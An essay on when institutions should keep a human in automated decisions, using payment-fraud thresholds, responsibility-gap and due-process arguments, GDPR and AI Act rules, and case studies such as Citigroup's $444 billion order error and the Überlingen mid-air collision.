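European payment rules are more flexible. They require extra proof of a customer's identity for many electronic payments but let providers skip it for some low-risk ones. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2017) ties the size of the exempt payments to the provider's fraud rate, so a provider that lets more fraud through loses the larger exemptions. Providers can exempt card payments of up to €100 if their fraud rate is at most 0.13%, but payments of up to €500 only if it is at most 0.01%.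 At those rates, the expected fraud is about 13 cents on a €100 payment and 5 cents on a €500 one.

These rules still use one average fraud rate for each type of payment, although the provider must also check each payment for warning signs. Under *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, the fraud rate includes stolen money the provider later recovers, so it measures how much fraud gets through rather than how much money is finally lost.

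A fixed limit is still useful as a backstop, because a good forgery may get a low risk score. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes handling low-risk, reversible actions automatically but having a human review any action that is irreversible, unusual or high-impact. The bank could use the formula for most payments but send every transfer above $1 million to an officer, whatever its score.

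## Reasons to keep a person that do not depend on accuracy

Suppose a bank finds that its software is more accurate than its staff and that a reviewer would catch too few errors to be worth her cost. The bank might still want a person involved, so that someone can explain a decision, reconsider it or answer for it.

Keeping a person for these reasons means accepting mistakes that the software would not have made. Huq (2020) recounts in *A Right to a Human Decision* that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who took over found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Anyone who prefers human decisions on grounds other than accuracy has to explain why those grounds outweigh losses in accuracy like Flint's.

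How much accuracy is lost by keeping a person depends on what she does. She could decide every case, hear appeals from people who object to a decision, or answer for the results without handling individual cases. Deciding every case loses the most accuracy, and answering for the results loses almost none. Many arguments for a human decision-maker support only having a person hear appeals or only having one answer for the results.

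### Responsibility gaps

If nobody could have predicted what a machine would do, it may seem unfair to hold anybody responsible for the harm it causes. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn create this problem. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose what to do.

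For ordinary machines, this principle shows whom to blame. The operator can predict from the manual what the machine will do, so she takes responsibility for the results of using it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle is normally the only one to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

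A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory doesn't fit this scheme. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn from the building's traffic. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer used a sound learning method but could not predict what the lifts would learn. Because they learn by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable, so an error doesn't prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for everything they do. He thought it unrealistic to give them up, which left society with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not fill.

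Payment software trained on millions of past transfers raises the same problem. If it sends $2 million to a fraudster, its programmers may be able to show that they did their work properly and could not have foreseen that payment.

The best reply is that the law often makes people pay for harm they could not foresee. An employer may have to pay for damage an employee does at work, even after hiring and training him carefully. A bank chose to install its software, profits from it and can insure against its errors, so it would not be strange to make the bank pay when the software fails. Matthias treated moral responsibility and legal liability together, whereas this reply separates them. He also conceded part of it, accepting that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, and that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents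 that are nobody's fault.

Another reply is that people still control the decisions that matter most. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, distinguishes original decisions, which set rules, from derivative ones, which apply them. In her example, a nurse places a young woman with chest pain low in the queue because the hospital's guidelines class her as low-risk, and the patient has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible, not the nurse who applied them correctly. Alrawashdeh would let computers make derivative decisions, provided each one traces back to a person willing to take responsibility for it.

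Learning software is a difficult case for this view because nobody wrote its guidelines. But people at the bank chose its training data, set its objective and approved it for payments up to a certain size. They could have chosen differently, even though they could not foresee each payment.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argued that there are at least four responsibility gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the harm to the people affected, nobody who can account for it to the public, and nobody who knew it was their job to prevent it. Making the bank refund a customer compensates them but leaves the last three gaps open. The powerful can also avoid paying. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore rules. Having an officer approve each payment would not solve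 that enforcement problem.

Responsibility is therefore a good reason to have a person who answers for the results. At a bank, that could be a named manager with the power to refuse new software and switch it off. But responsibility isn't a reason to have anyone approve individual payments.

### Blaming the nearest operator

An institution may be tempted to fill the gap by making the approver responsible, since her name is on the decision. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure she had little control over. This protects the reputation of the technology and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

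One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off part of the water supply, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported the accident as human error. The operators had made it worse, but the designers had not given them the information they needed, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filter that clogged that night.

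In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two junior pilots in control who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the plane crashed about four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor because it iced up, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

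Elish also points out that certification rules made it hard to blame the autopilot. Under those rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the handover itself causes an accident, only the pilot can officially have failed.

The same thing happened after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. But within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

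These cases don't show that operators are usually innocent. The Uber driver was there to watch the road, and the Air France pilots had enough information to save the plane. Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often the pattern occurs. She also studied whom the public blames, not whom courts hold liable. In one of her counterexamples, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The machine's operators had no way to see that it had malfunctioned, and investigators had already traced the fault by the time the public heard of the accidents.

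A payments officer could easily end up in the same position as the pilots. If she approves 400 payments in an eight-hour day, she has just over a minute for each. Suppose the bank's tests show that she stops 5% of forgeries. If the bank disciplines her for approving one of the other 95%, it is blaming her for a failure it had predicted. Her signature gives the bank someone to blame but does little to make the payment safer.

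An approver can fairly answer for a decision only if she had the information, time and authority to make a different one. If she lacked any of these, the manager who gave her the job should answer for it. Many employees could end up in this position, because human oversight has become a central part of efforts around the world to regulate government algorithms, as Green (2021) notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

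### Reasons and a hearing

People who lose a benefit or a loan often want to know why and to give their side. The law professor Danielle Citron made an early and influential argument of this kind in *Technological Due Process* (2008). In Cox's (2026) summary, algorithmic decision-making often disregards the values of due process and of rulemaking.

Due process is the right to fair treatment before the state takes something away, and it usually includes notice of the reasons and a chance to answer them. If an automated letter stops a benefit without giving a usable reason, the claimant has nothing to answer. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, the government sent welfare recipients automated demands for debts that many of them did not owe.

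Rulemaking values concern who decides the rules. Suppose a law stops unemployment benefit for anyone who refuses work without good reason, and a programmer writes code that stops it for anyone who misses an interview. The programmer has changed the rule, although no legislature voted on the change and nobody had a chance to comment on it. Human officials also misapply rules, but the program applies the wrong rule to everyone at once. A person who hears appeals could correct individual cases, but someone has to check the code against the law to prevent the error.

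A more fundamental argument is that each person deserves a judgement of her own case, not only of the group she resembles. Reuben Binns (2020), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, calls this individual justice. Software that learns from past cases can judge an applicant only by what happened in similar cases. If 30% of past borrowers with files like hers defaulted, she gets a 30% risk score, whatever she intends to do. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely on what is easy to quantify and neglect everything else, and that this changes the nature of the decision.

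*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives the example of a student who keeps doing badly in exams. A teacher who talks to him may learn that he has an undiagnosed learning disability or looks after his siblings, and can then offer him more time or a different kind of test. A system that applies the same standard to every student would fail him.

Part of this argument is about accuracy. If the conversation shows that the student knows more than he showed in his exams, the teacher has better information than the system, and that advantage belongs in a fair comparison of the two. Individual justice is a separate reason only if the student is entitled to the conversation even when it won't change his grade.

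People also judge individuals by generalising. A loan officer who distrusts an applicant because he avoids a question is relying on what such behaviour meant in other people, though she may consider more facts about him than the software does. If she makes exceptions for applicants who tell their story well, those who are shy or speak the language badly may lose out. But unlike software that only sorts files, she can let the applicant tell her which facts matter.

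Another version of the argument appeals to dignity. Cox quotes Meg Leta Jones, who wrote in 2017 that treating a person "in a wholly computational manner" reduces their dignity. Huq cites a 2018 study by Binns and colleagues in which some participants thought it unfair for an algorithm to make an important decision from past data at all. But a hurried official who reads out a standard refusal doesn't show much respect either, so human involvement protects dignity only if the official listens.

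Huq considers whether people should have a general right to a human decision when the state imposes a burden or hands out a benefit. He examines four possible grounds: people are more accurate, individuals have an interest in taking part and offering reasons, machine decisions lack individual consideration and proper reasoning, and automation harms society as a whole, for instance by affecting who holds power. He concludes that none of them supports such a right.

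He argues that people should instead have a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". Courts could enforce this right, which would include protection for due process, privacy and equality. On this view, someone treated badly by a faulty system needs a better system, and would gain little from an official who makes more mistakes. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* takes the same position and suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI.

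Huq also shows that a right to a human decision is hard to define. People choose the data, design the software and set its targets, so almost every machine decision already involves people. Those who demand a human decision must therefore care about when a person gets involved. They want someone to look at their case after the machine has classified it, which is close to asking for an appeal.

Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that the US has concentrated on rules for whole systems, and that individuals also need a right to contest the decisions made about them. Huq himself retells the case of Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, who was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake was found only because one conscientious official looked into it. Even a very accurate system will sometimes make a mistake like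 this, and improving its average accuracy doesn't help the person it has already harmed.

Appeals can also make decisions worse overall. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq imagines that mostly wealthy parents appeal against their children's low grades, even when the grades are right. Suppose software grades 1,000 students and marks 30 of them too low. Ten of the 30 appeal, and teachers correct eight of their grades. Another 100 students whose low grades were right also appeal, and teachers wrongly raise 15 of them. The number of wrong grades rises from 30 to 37, and the mistakes now favour children whose parents appealed. Huq therefore wants reviews of the system's overall performance as well as of individual complaints.

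Tasioulas, in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, stresses that procedures matter in themselves, and not only for the outcomes they produce. A student who loses a grade appeal may still have gained something if a teacher read her work and answered her objections. Whether that is worth seven more wrong grades is a question of values, and the answer is probably different for a school test than for a prison sentence.

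Citron's and Binns's arguments are strongest as reasons to have a person hear appeals. They rarely require a person to decide every case, because most people accept most decisions and only some want a hearing. But when a decision does its harm before anyone can appeal, the hearing has to come first. A court can't give back a month in jail, for example, whereas a bank can reconsider a loan refusal the following week.

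### Machine judges and human values

Some critics would keep machines out of certain decisions no matter how well the machines performed. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum held this view about the work of judges and psychiatrists. Moor quotes him as accepting that computers could make judicial decisions, perhaps even correct ones, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Weizenbaum thought a computer's intelligence must be alien to human concerns, so a computer judge would be like an outsider deciding another culture's affairs.

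Moor replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from outside a community may treat its illnesses better than anyone in it, and a computer can give good advice on infections without having had an infection. He also found the word "bases" unclear. If it means the computer's inner workings, Weizenbaum had not shown why they matter. If it means the reasons the computer gives, they might be excellent and include detailed precedents and even a superb theory of justice.

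This answers the claim that a computer could never judge well, but Weizenbaum also objected that it should not judge at all. Alrawashdeh offers a better defence of that position. She thinks only a being that grasps moral reasons can wrong someone. If a judge sentences a man unjustly, he can say the judge wronged him and resent the judge for it, and the judge can admit it. If a machine sentences him unjustly, resenting it makes little more sense than resenting a heart attack. Alrawashdeh argues that victims often need to confront whoever wronged them, and that we would lose something important if machines made the decisions that matter most.

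The man could still accuse the officials who put the machine in court, much as Alrawashdeh's patient could accuse the people who wrote the guidelines. Her own distinction counts judges among those who make derivative decisions, because they apply laws that others wrote. That is too simple for sentencing, where the law often leaves a wide range and the judge has to decide how much punishment a crime deserves. Every such decision sets a small part of the standard, so the argument supports a human judge at sentencing better than it supports a human officer who checks whether an invoice is genuine.

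Moor looked for a general limit and rejected three plausible ones.

| Rule that Moor rejected | Why it is tempting | His counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Computers should never make decisions that people want to make | People enjoy running their own lives, down to which shoe to put on first | A computer whose medical decisions would save many more lives |
| Computers should never make decisions that people make better | Nobody wants a less competent doctor | Factory work or long space journeys that are so dull or dangerous that sparing people is worth some loss of competence |
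| Computers should never make decisions that people can't override | Machines might take control | Cars that drive themselves safely and crash much more often when people intervene |

The last of these rules has the most support today. Moor's counterexample is more realistic than it was in 1979, since most bail judges who overrode an algorithm made outcomes worse. But his example assumes we already know that the overrides do harm. An institution usually learns this only after years of keeping records, and conditions can change afterwards. Moor's example is a reason against letting every driver overrule the car at every moment, but it gives no reason to stop the operator from taking a faulty fleet off the road.

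Moor concluded that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which come first. We judge all other decisions by these goals, so if a computer changed them, we would have no standard for judging the change. These goals include promoting human life and happiness, and he feared changes such as promoting the welfare of computers at the expense of people. He admitted that this rules out very little, since people rarely change their basic goals. A payments system that follows the bank's goals would not break this rule.

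He added that people remain responsible for asking how competent a computer is and why using one is better. This responsibility can't pass to the computer because, as he put it, you can't sue one. He worried that economic pressure would stop people from asking these questions.

Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that Moor's limit is impossible to maintain. She argues that we can't hand over the decisions and keep the values for ourselves, because values are intertwined with the way computers make decisions.

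If a bank's fraud software blocks every payment with at least a 1% chance of fraud, then at the cut-off it delays 99 honest customers to stop one thief. Someone can accept the software's estimates and still think, because of their values, that this threshold is too harsh on honest customers. Similarly, a bail algorithm that predicts only missed court dates gives no weight to a defendant's job or children. The designers may have chosen that outcome because it was the easiest to measure, without deciding that jobs and children don't matter.

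Johnson's objection is serious if Moor meant that people could settle values once and leave the rest to the machine. A more modest version of Moor's limit survives, in which people look for the value choices in a system, such as the 1% cut-off, and approve or change them. They will miss some, especially in software that has learned its own patterns, so they have to keep looking while the system is in use. A bank, for example, might discover only from complaints that its system delays recent immigrants' payments more often than other people's.

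This gives a person the job of setting the machine's aims and limits and answering for them. It requires a person to decide each case only when the values can't be settled in advance, as in sentencing. Although Huq is sceptical about a right to human decisions, he also thinks that machines should not make ethical or morally charged judgements. He would also exclude them where nothing measurable tracks what matters, as when an employer has no good measure of its staff's performance.

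### Where the law draws the line

European and American law gives people some protection against fully automated decisions, but the rules give the person different jobs.

| Rule | What it restricts | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 22 of the GDPR | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on an individual | Takes part in the decision or, where an exception applies, reconsiders it on request |
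| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Mainly automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records | In most other cases, reconsiders the decision on request |
| EU: Article 14 of the AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Oversees the system and can intervene |
| Wisconsin: *State v. Loomis* (2016) | Risk scores as the determinative factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community | Decides |

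Article 22 allows wide exceptions to its apparent right to a human decision. A company may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person or if the person has explicitly consented. The company must then let the person ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the result, so in these cases Article 22 in effect guarantees an appeal. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* criticises the lack of guidance on how to judge the quality of such a review.

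Article 22 also raises the question of who made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay. A lender turned a woman down because of her score, and she asked SCHUFA for information about it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. According to Baum and Laux, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to give someone a contract.

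Without the judgment, SCHUFA could have said that the lender decided, the lender could have said that it only followed the score, and the applicant would have had nobody to challenge. Having an employee at the lender who almost always follows the score doesn't make the decision a human one. But the ruling leaves unclear how strongly a lender must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision.

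The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and relaxed it in 2025. The new law permits most significant automated decisions, provided that the organisation tells people about them and lets them make their case, get a person to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. Under the law, a decision counts as fully automated if no person is meaningfully involved in it, which should make it harder for organisations to rely on a token approver. Parliament thus moved away from having a person make the decision and towards having a person hear appeals, which is roughly the approach that the arguments of Citron and Binns support.

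According to Corrêa and colleagues, Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires oversight mainly to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and doesn't mention human autonomy as an aim. This justification depends largely on people catching errors, so it is about accuracy. They find that the Act only partly supports accountability and empathy, the other aims they associate with oversight. It doesn't directly regulate who is liable for harm, though the way it divides duties between a system's suppliers and its users will probably influence who gets the blame.

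The EU has also postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud.

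None of the European rules requires a bank to have a person approve a large corporate transfer. Article 22 of the GDPR protects individuals, so a company paying a supplier can't rely on it, and fraud detection is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The law mostly deals with refused loans and benefits, but a bank that automates payments has to worry just as much about approving a payment it should have refused.

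### A person for refusals only

An institution can also let a machine approve cases but require a person to make any refusal. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) adopts a rule of this kind for deciding which households get humanitarian aid first. The system may put cases in a queue for human review, but "it may not reject anyone on its own". A person makes the judgement, can veto the machine's ranking and sets the weight of each criterion. A family that is refused help can then ask a person why.

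The rule makes sense because giving a family aid by mistake costs the programme some money, while wrongly refusing a family may leave it hungry. Machines quite often refuse people who qualify. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest households and missed 53% of those it was meant to reach. The government's alternative, which was to choose whole areas, would have missed between 55% and 67%.

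When money is short, however, a low place in the queue can amount to a refusal. Suppose 20,000 households apply and there is money for 5,000. Staff work down the machine's list and stop when the money runs out, around the 6,000th household. The household in 15,000th place gets nothing, though no person has rejected it or looked at its case. To keep the promise, staff would also have to review cases from the bottom of the list. Nowak had also not yet trained the system on real data, so there is no evidence of how well people would correct its ranking.

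For loans, the rule is cheaper than having officers decide everything. If software approves 700 of 1,000 applications, officers need to review only the 300 it would refuse. They can help applicants whom the software misjudged, and those who still don't get a loan have someone to argue with. Officers can add only one kind of mistake, which is lending to people who won't repay. If they overturn 40 refusals and 20 of those borrowers default, the bank has to decide whether helping the other 20 was worth the losses.

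The same rule works badly for payments. It would let software release any transfer and require an officer's confirmation only to block one. That protects honest customers from delay, but it doesn't protect a customer whose $20 million is about to go to a fraudster. Refusing the transfer can cost him a late fee, while approving it can cost him the money for good, so a bank that wants an officer to protect him has to have her review the transfer before it is approved.

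## Designing a human check that works

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. Automatic limits blocked most of it, but the people assigned to watch for such errors didn't stop any of the rest. Two UK regulators published detailed accounts of what went wrong. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises their safety and soundness.

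### Citigroup's $444 billion order

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the order screen had one box for an order's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of orders in 349 stocks worth about 7,600 times what the trader intended.

The trader then checked the size of the basket in a field that should have shown the number of units multiplied by their price. But the price feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right apart from the minus sign. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

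Next, a pop-up box listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, limits that the user can't override, and the others from soft blocks, which the user can override. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without reading the whole list. The hard blocks cancelled part of the basket. A final box showed the total value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

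The orders went to an algorithm that sold the shares gradually over the day, which limited the damage. Eleven minutes later, the trader opened a separate system that tracked the desk's risk and saw a large, fast-growing position that made no sense. By the time the trader managed to cancel the order at 09:10, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after discounts for settling early.

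Accounts of the case differ on how much of the order the controls blocked, because they count different stages.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused them on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing stopped them until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

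The hard blocks alone stopped $248 billion. The FCA (2024) gave $255 billion when it announced its fine, which includes the seven orders that the trading system refused. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, says that automated systems blocked 95%, which is roughly right if that figure includes the suspended orders. Citigroup had sold some shares from most of those orders before the controls suspended them.

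Two teams should have noticed the order while it was trading. The staff who normally monitored such orders were on leave, and the desk covering for them did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. The desk was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and phoning other desks to find the cause. The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, then followed up four hours later.

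### Limits that nobody should override alone

The FCA thought the most important fault was that the London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, and the same limit in London would have cancelled the whole order. London had a $100 million soft block on the total, but that morning its warning showed only that the system could not find the total because market data was missing. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to read it.

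London's hard block on order value applied to each stock separately and allowed up to $2 billion per stock, so orders totalling $196 billion got past it. A bank that caps each payment but not the total has the same weakness.

A hard block makes sense at a level that legitimate transactions almost never reach. A $4 billion limit would delay a genuine $5 billion order until someone with authority raised the limit, but without a limit, one typing error can move the market. A soft block suits transactions that are unusual but often correct, such as a customer's largest payment so far, because someone has to judge them individually.

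An institution can use both kinds of block on the same measure. Citigroup had a soft block on orders above 30% of a stock's average daily trading volume and a hard block at 95%. The hard block covered orders that went straight to the market but not those that went through Citigroup's algorithms. The FCA found that the 95% limit would have cancelled every order in the basket.

Hard blocks also need maintenance. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% when the pandemic made prices swing widely in March 2020. That may have been reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed the change for two years. The PRA also found that traders using another system had changed a limit about 985 times in 14 months without approval, which they didn't know they needed. Only 31 of the changes were increases, but anyone who can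 raise a hard block's limit without approval can in effect override the block.

A block can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021, a software fault switched off a Citigroup control on duplicate orders. The firm found out in May, when the exchange noticed that the firm's system had generated more than a million orders for a single stock. A bank should therefore test regularly that each block still works, give temporary changes an end date, and have someone other than the users control its limits.

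Soft blocks, by contrast, fail because people stop reading them. In November 2020, a trader on the same London desk closed a warning that turned out to matter, explaining that data problems often triggered it. Linklaters suggests that a screen that let traders dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click may have trained them to do so. Citigroup's own auditors reported in 2020 that managers did not monitor whether overrides were appropriate.

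A bank could put the total value first, show serious warnings separately, and record how often staff override each warning. If staff override a warning 99% of the time and are nearly always right, the threshold for showing it is probably too low. But clearer warnings won't prevent every error. The Citigroup trader clicked "OK" on a final box that showed a total of $196 billion.

### Who decides when there are only seconds

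Sometimes there is no time to discuss a warning, so people need to know in advance whose instruction to follow. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board both aircraft. Each had a collision-avoidance system (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate, so that if one tells its crew to climb, the other tells its crew to descend.

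The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, gives the sequence.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both systems warn their crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says to climb, and the pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
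| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports that it is descending, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot points this out too |

The controller's plan would probably have prevented the crash if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS plan would have prevented it if the Tupolev had climbed. But the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both planes descended. The controller did not know what TCAS had told either crew.

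The Tupolev crew's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions and TCAS as a help when the crew had no contact with a controller. The BFU blamed the collision on the crew's descent and the controller's late instruction, and also on incomplete and partly contradictory international rules. It thought the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

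There had been earlier warnings. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes how two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided in January 2001 after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS. The European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol was preparing a safety notice, *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002), when the Überlingen collision happened. The notice included another case of contradictory instructions and told all crews to follow TCAS.

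The rule is now clear that crews must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend, even when a controller says the opposite. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Eurocontrol puts these instructions ahead of everything except fundamental dangers such as hitting the ground.

People were right to give TCAS the final say over another person because it has one narrow task, has current information about both aircraft, and works only if both crews obey it. These specific reasons do not show that an AI agent should overrule a payments officer.

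A bank can usually hold a payment, whereas a pilot can't stop an aircraft in mid-air. The bank could let either the software or the officer stop a payment, and require someone else to approve its release if the two disagree. This would delay some honest payments, so the bank would need someone available to settle disagreements quickly. When losses are growing by the second, software should stop the transactions before people investigate. At Citigroup, automatic controls were suspending orders while staff were still reading the news to find out why the market had fallen.

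### What a reviewer needs

Requiring a human overseer by law doesn't give her what she needs to do the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on an account that sets four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own conduct (she must not be exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. A payments officer therefore needs enough time, the right skills, real authority to refuse, and some information from outside the software she is checking.

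**Time.** In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave 12 people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to misjudge. The workshops measured people's experience, not how many errors they caught, but they suggest that an officer with too many payments to check should check fewer of them, but properly.

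The Zurich controller also had too much to do. He was working alone because his colleague was resting, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He also had to handle a third aircraft, which meant using two workstations. Maintenance work had disabled his telephone lines and the visual alert that would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision.

**Competence.** An officer has to know what a bad payment looks like and what to do when she finds one. The desk covering for Citigroup's monitoring team normally handled orders from outside clients, not the firm's own. The Tupolev's crew had received TCAS training but could not practise in a simulator because theirs did not have the system. A bank should let officers practise on realistic forgeries, and should not assume that anyone who is free can stand in for them.

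**Authority.** The Tupolev's copilot was right twice, but he had no official role on that flight and his commander overruled him. A payments officer is in much the same position if she can only recommend that a manager stop a payment, or if her bonus depends on how many she approves. The bank should let her hold any payment on her own authority, and check whether officers who often refuse payments get worse appraisals. A mistaken hold usually costs much less than a missed fraud.

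A human check needs information that is independent of the entry being checked. The Citigroup trader checked the order before sending it, but looked at a field that only repeated the typed number. The separate risk system revealed the error because it calculated the desk's position from the trades.

Adding approvers doesn't solve this problem. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Several people had to approve the transfer, but the thieves had tampered with the software that displayed it. The approvers saw what looked like a routine transfer and authorised a different one.

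An officer who reads only the software's summary of an invoice could make the same mistake. She should see the original invoice and the customer's payment history. For a large payment to a new account, she should also phone the supplier on a number the bank already has on file, because a forged invoice may give the forger's number. These checks take time, so the bank should reserve them for payments with a large enough expected loss.

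Motivation is harder to provide. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections changed anything. After the researchers improved the screen, the tutors liked being able to choose which conversations to review and to share findings with each other, but they still didn't know whether their work mattered. Eight tutors are too few to show how common this is, and the stakes were low. Even so, a bank can easily tell officers what happened to the payments they stopped, which would also help them learn.

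### Testing the reviewer

Even if an officer has everything she needs, the bank has to find out whether she catches errors. The most direct test is to plant forged invoices in her queue.

A small test measures the catch rate only roughly. If she stops 15 of 30 forgeries, her measured rate is 50%, but the 95% range runs from about 31% to 69%. In the earlier example, where each review costs $5.20 and one payment in 10,000 is wrong, the loss above which a review pays for itself is then somewhere between about $75,000 and $165,000. If she stopped half of 300 forgeries, the range for her catch rate would narrow to between 44% and 56%. A bank could reach 300 quickly by testing ten officers with 30 forgeries each, but this would measure the team's catch rate far more precisely than any one officer's.

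Planted errors can also keep officers alert, since people tend to miss things they rarely see. At airports, software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and screeners then learn whether they spotted them. If a bank plants forgeries all the time, its measured catch rate will also be closer to its rate on real fraud, because officers will work under the same conditions in both cases. The forgeries have to be varied and realistic, or officers will learn to recognise the tests.

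The bank should also count false stops. An officer who expects punishment for every forgery she misses can protect herself by blocking anything slightly unusual. Her catch rate will look excellent, but honest customers will have to wait.

It should also test the whole chain of checks, not just the officer. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. A test order for $444 billion, kept away from the real market, could have shown how much would get through. Linklaters suggests switching off one control during such a test to see whether the others make up for it. For a bank that relies on an officer to catch what its software misses, this could mean having the software approve a forgery and seeing whether anyone stops it.

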